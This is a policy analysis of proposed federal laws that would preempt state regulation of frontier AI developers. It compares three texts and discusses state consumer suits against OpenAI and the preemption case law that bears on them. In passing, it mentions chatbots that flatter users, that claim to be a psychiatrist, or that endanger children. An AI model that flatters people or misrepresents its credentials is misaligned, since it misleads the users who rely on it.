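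Anthropic's draft bill is still only a company's proposal. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft only put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes that statement and replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

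### How each text would affect state powers

This table shows how the three texts affect states' powers over frontier developers. The entries for Anthropic's draft are estimates, based on reports that it targets state AI laws and not general laws.

| State power | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDAP suits over false statements | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| UDAP suits over design and children's safety | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Probably kept |
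| Investigations | Kept, with access to federal reports | Kept, with access to federal reports | Probably kept |
| Charity supervision | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| Professional licensing | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| A new state licence to train models | Barred for three years | Not clearly barred | Unclear |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Largely barred for three years | Largely barred | Probably barred in part |
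| Rules for insurers that use AI | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| Rules for vendors of insurance models | Mostly kept | Probably kept | Unclear |

Both congressional texts would leave UDAP, charity and licensing laws in force because those laws apply to businesses or professionals generally. Pennsylvania could still sue over a chatbot that claims to be a psychiatrist. California and Delaware could still enforce the safety terms of OpenAI's restructuring, which rest on charity law and the company's consent.

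Attorneys general would probably investigate more effectively under either text. An office that now learns of an incident from the news could receive the developer's own report and use it to draft a civil investigative demand under its consumer statute, which both texts would leave in place.

Insurance rules mostly govern how insurers use a model. A commissioner who requires a vendor to document how it trained a pricing model comes closer to regulating development. But neither text's summary mentions insurance regulation, and if the full texts don't either, the McCarran-Ferguson Act would give a state law on insurance rates a good chance of surviving preemption.

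The frontier statutes would lose the most, though some parts might survive. California could argue that SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers would remain, because protecting employees is not one of the three subjects that section 9 reserves. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act also describes no whistleblower section, whereas the June draft had one.

The FRONTIER Act would block Governor Newsom's November proposals for independent testing during training and wider incident reporting, because both fall within the Act's three reserved subjects. His proposed emergency shutdown power does not obviously fall within any of them, so California could arguably still order a model shut down. A developer would argue that a state shutdown conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, which has its own hearings and time limits. That argument is strong, even though the bill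 makes those orders the exclusive route only for federal officials and does not mention states.

### When a consumer lawsuit demands changes to training

The outcome is hardest to predict for a suit like Florida's, in which the state relies on a general consumer law but asks for an order about how OpenAI develops models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also asks where to draw the line between development and deployment.

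Florida would first argue that the text of the June draft does not block its UDAP act. The draft bars laws that specifically regulate AI development, but its savings clause protects general laws, and the UDAP act does not mention AI. *Altria v. Good* (2008) supports that reading. Smokers in Maine sued under the state's UDAP law over cigarettes advertised as "light". A federal statute barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising, but the Supreme Court let the case continue because the smokers relied on a general duty not to deceive.

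OpenAI would cite *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). In that case, state attorneys general had written detailed guidelines on how airlines should advertise fares and threatened to enforce them through their general consumer statutes. The Supreme Court held that federal airline law blocked the guidelines, even though the statutes were general, because the states were using them to regulate fares. The airline statute displaced any state law "relating to" fares, which is far broader than "specifically regulating", so *Morales* is not a perfect match. But it shows why a judge might look at what the state is asking for as well as the statute it cites.

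The states could try to avoid the problem by asking for a sales ban instead. A court might order OpenAI not to offer Floridians any model it trained without outside monitors, and the June draft preserves rules about "offering" AI. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar move in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouse operations to the federal government, and California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Court treated the sales ban as a rule about how slaughterhouses operate, and it would probably treat a ban on selling models trained without outside monitors as a rule about training.

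A sensible judge would therefore consider each of the state's requests separately. An order to stop false claims about safety should survive because it regulates advertising, and an order to check ages should survive because it regulates how the company offers its product. An order to make ChatGPT less flattering is harder to classify, because OpenAI might comply by changing the chatbot's standing instructions or might have to retrain the model. The state could protect itself by asking only for the result and letting the company choose the method. Florida's request to halt development until OpenAI has third-party guardrails is the most likely to be blocked, because it concerns only development.

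The FRONTIER Act would change the analysis somewhat. A demand to halt training does not clearly concern transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but "third-party guardrails" sounds much like outside verification, and Arkansas's request for independent monitors sounds even more like it. The word "obligations" in section 9 may also matter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices covered duties that juries enforce through common-law claims, as well as statutes. OpenAI could argue that a court order likewise creates an obligation. Florida would point to the Act's savings clause, which the device statute in *Riegel* did not have in that form.

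Congress could settle much of this by adding one sentence on whether a court that finds a violation of generally applicable law may order changes to a model's training.

A new federal law could also affect pending suits. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts usually apply the law in force when they decide whether to grant an injunction, but they hesitate to apply a new statute to past conduct without a clear instruction from Congress. OpenAI could therefore use a preemption law more easily against Florida's request about future models than against penalties for what it told customers in 2025.

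### The case for one national rule

The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. Obernolte and Trahan gave it as a reason for the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the July bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

The argument for federal preemption is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A carmaker can fit different parts for different states, but a developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. The strictest state's rule on training would in practice apply nationwide, including to people who had no vote in that state. If judges in two states ordered incompatible changes to the same model, the company might have to withdraw it from one of them.

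Another reason is that judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and sometimes classified information, which the federal government has and most attorneys general lack. The harm from such a weapon would also cross state borders, and it makes little sense for an Ohio resident's safety to depend on what California and New York require.

The patchwork of state frontier AI laws is fairly small so far. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, and Trahan's office names only one other state frontier statute, Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June draft came after that bill passed. The lawsuits create more conflicting demands, because at least ten states are asking for different changes to ChatGPT. Both congressional texts preserve general consumer law, so they would leave most of that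 conflict in place.

### The states' reply

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose adding a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They argued that states need to be able to respond quickly to new harms from AI, such as scams and chatbots that endanger children. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill.

Two state lawsuits support the point about speed. Florida sued OpenAI within six months of that letter, and California sued four months after the Hugging Face break-in, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Congress has also drawn much of the bill's text from state laws. For example, its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's.

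Safety groups make a related objection to the permanence of federal law. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn today's minimum standard for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

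The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on Steinhauser's test when compared with existing laws, because it would require more of the largest developers than SB 53 does. It does worse when compared with laws that states might pass next. If the required audits proved too weak, California could not require better ones, and any improvement would have to wait for Congress.

Mortgage lending shows the risk of blocking state action. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state lending laws, including some against predatory loans. This removed a second set of officials who might have caught bad loans early, though economists still argue about how much the exemption contributed to the financial crisis. In 2010 Congress narrowed the exemption and gave state attorneys general more power to enforce federal consumer rules.

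The June draft's three-year limit would have reduced this danger by forcing Congress to reconsider the law. A permanent law could also reduce it by letting states go beyond the federal minimum, as many environmental and employment statutes do. Developers would then lose some of the uniformity they want, but they could still base their compliance everywhere on one federal framework and one set of audits.

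In September 2026, 23 states called for federal regulation of AI. That call is consistent with the November letter, because a state can want the federal government to test the most dangerous models and still want to keep its own power to sue. Both congressional texts partly accommodate this position by preserving general law and letting attorneys general enforce the federal duties, but neither would let a state set a higher standard on the subjects it reserves.
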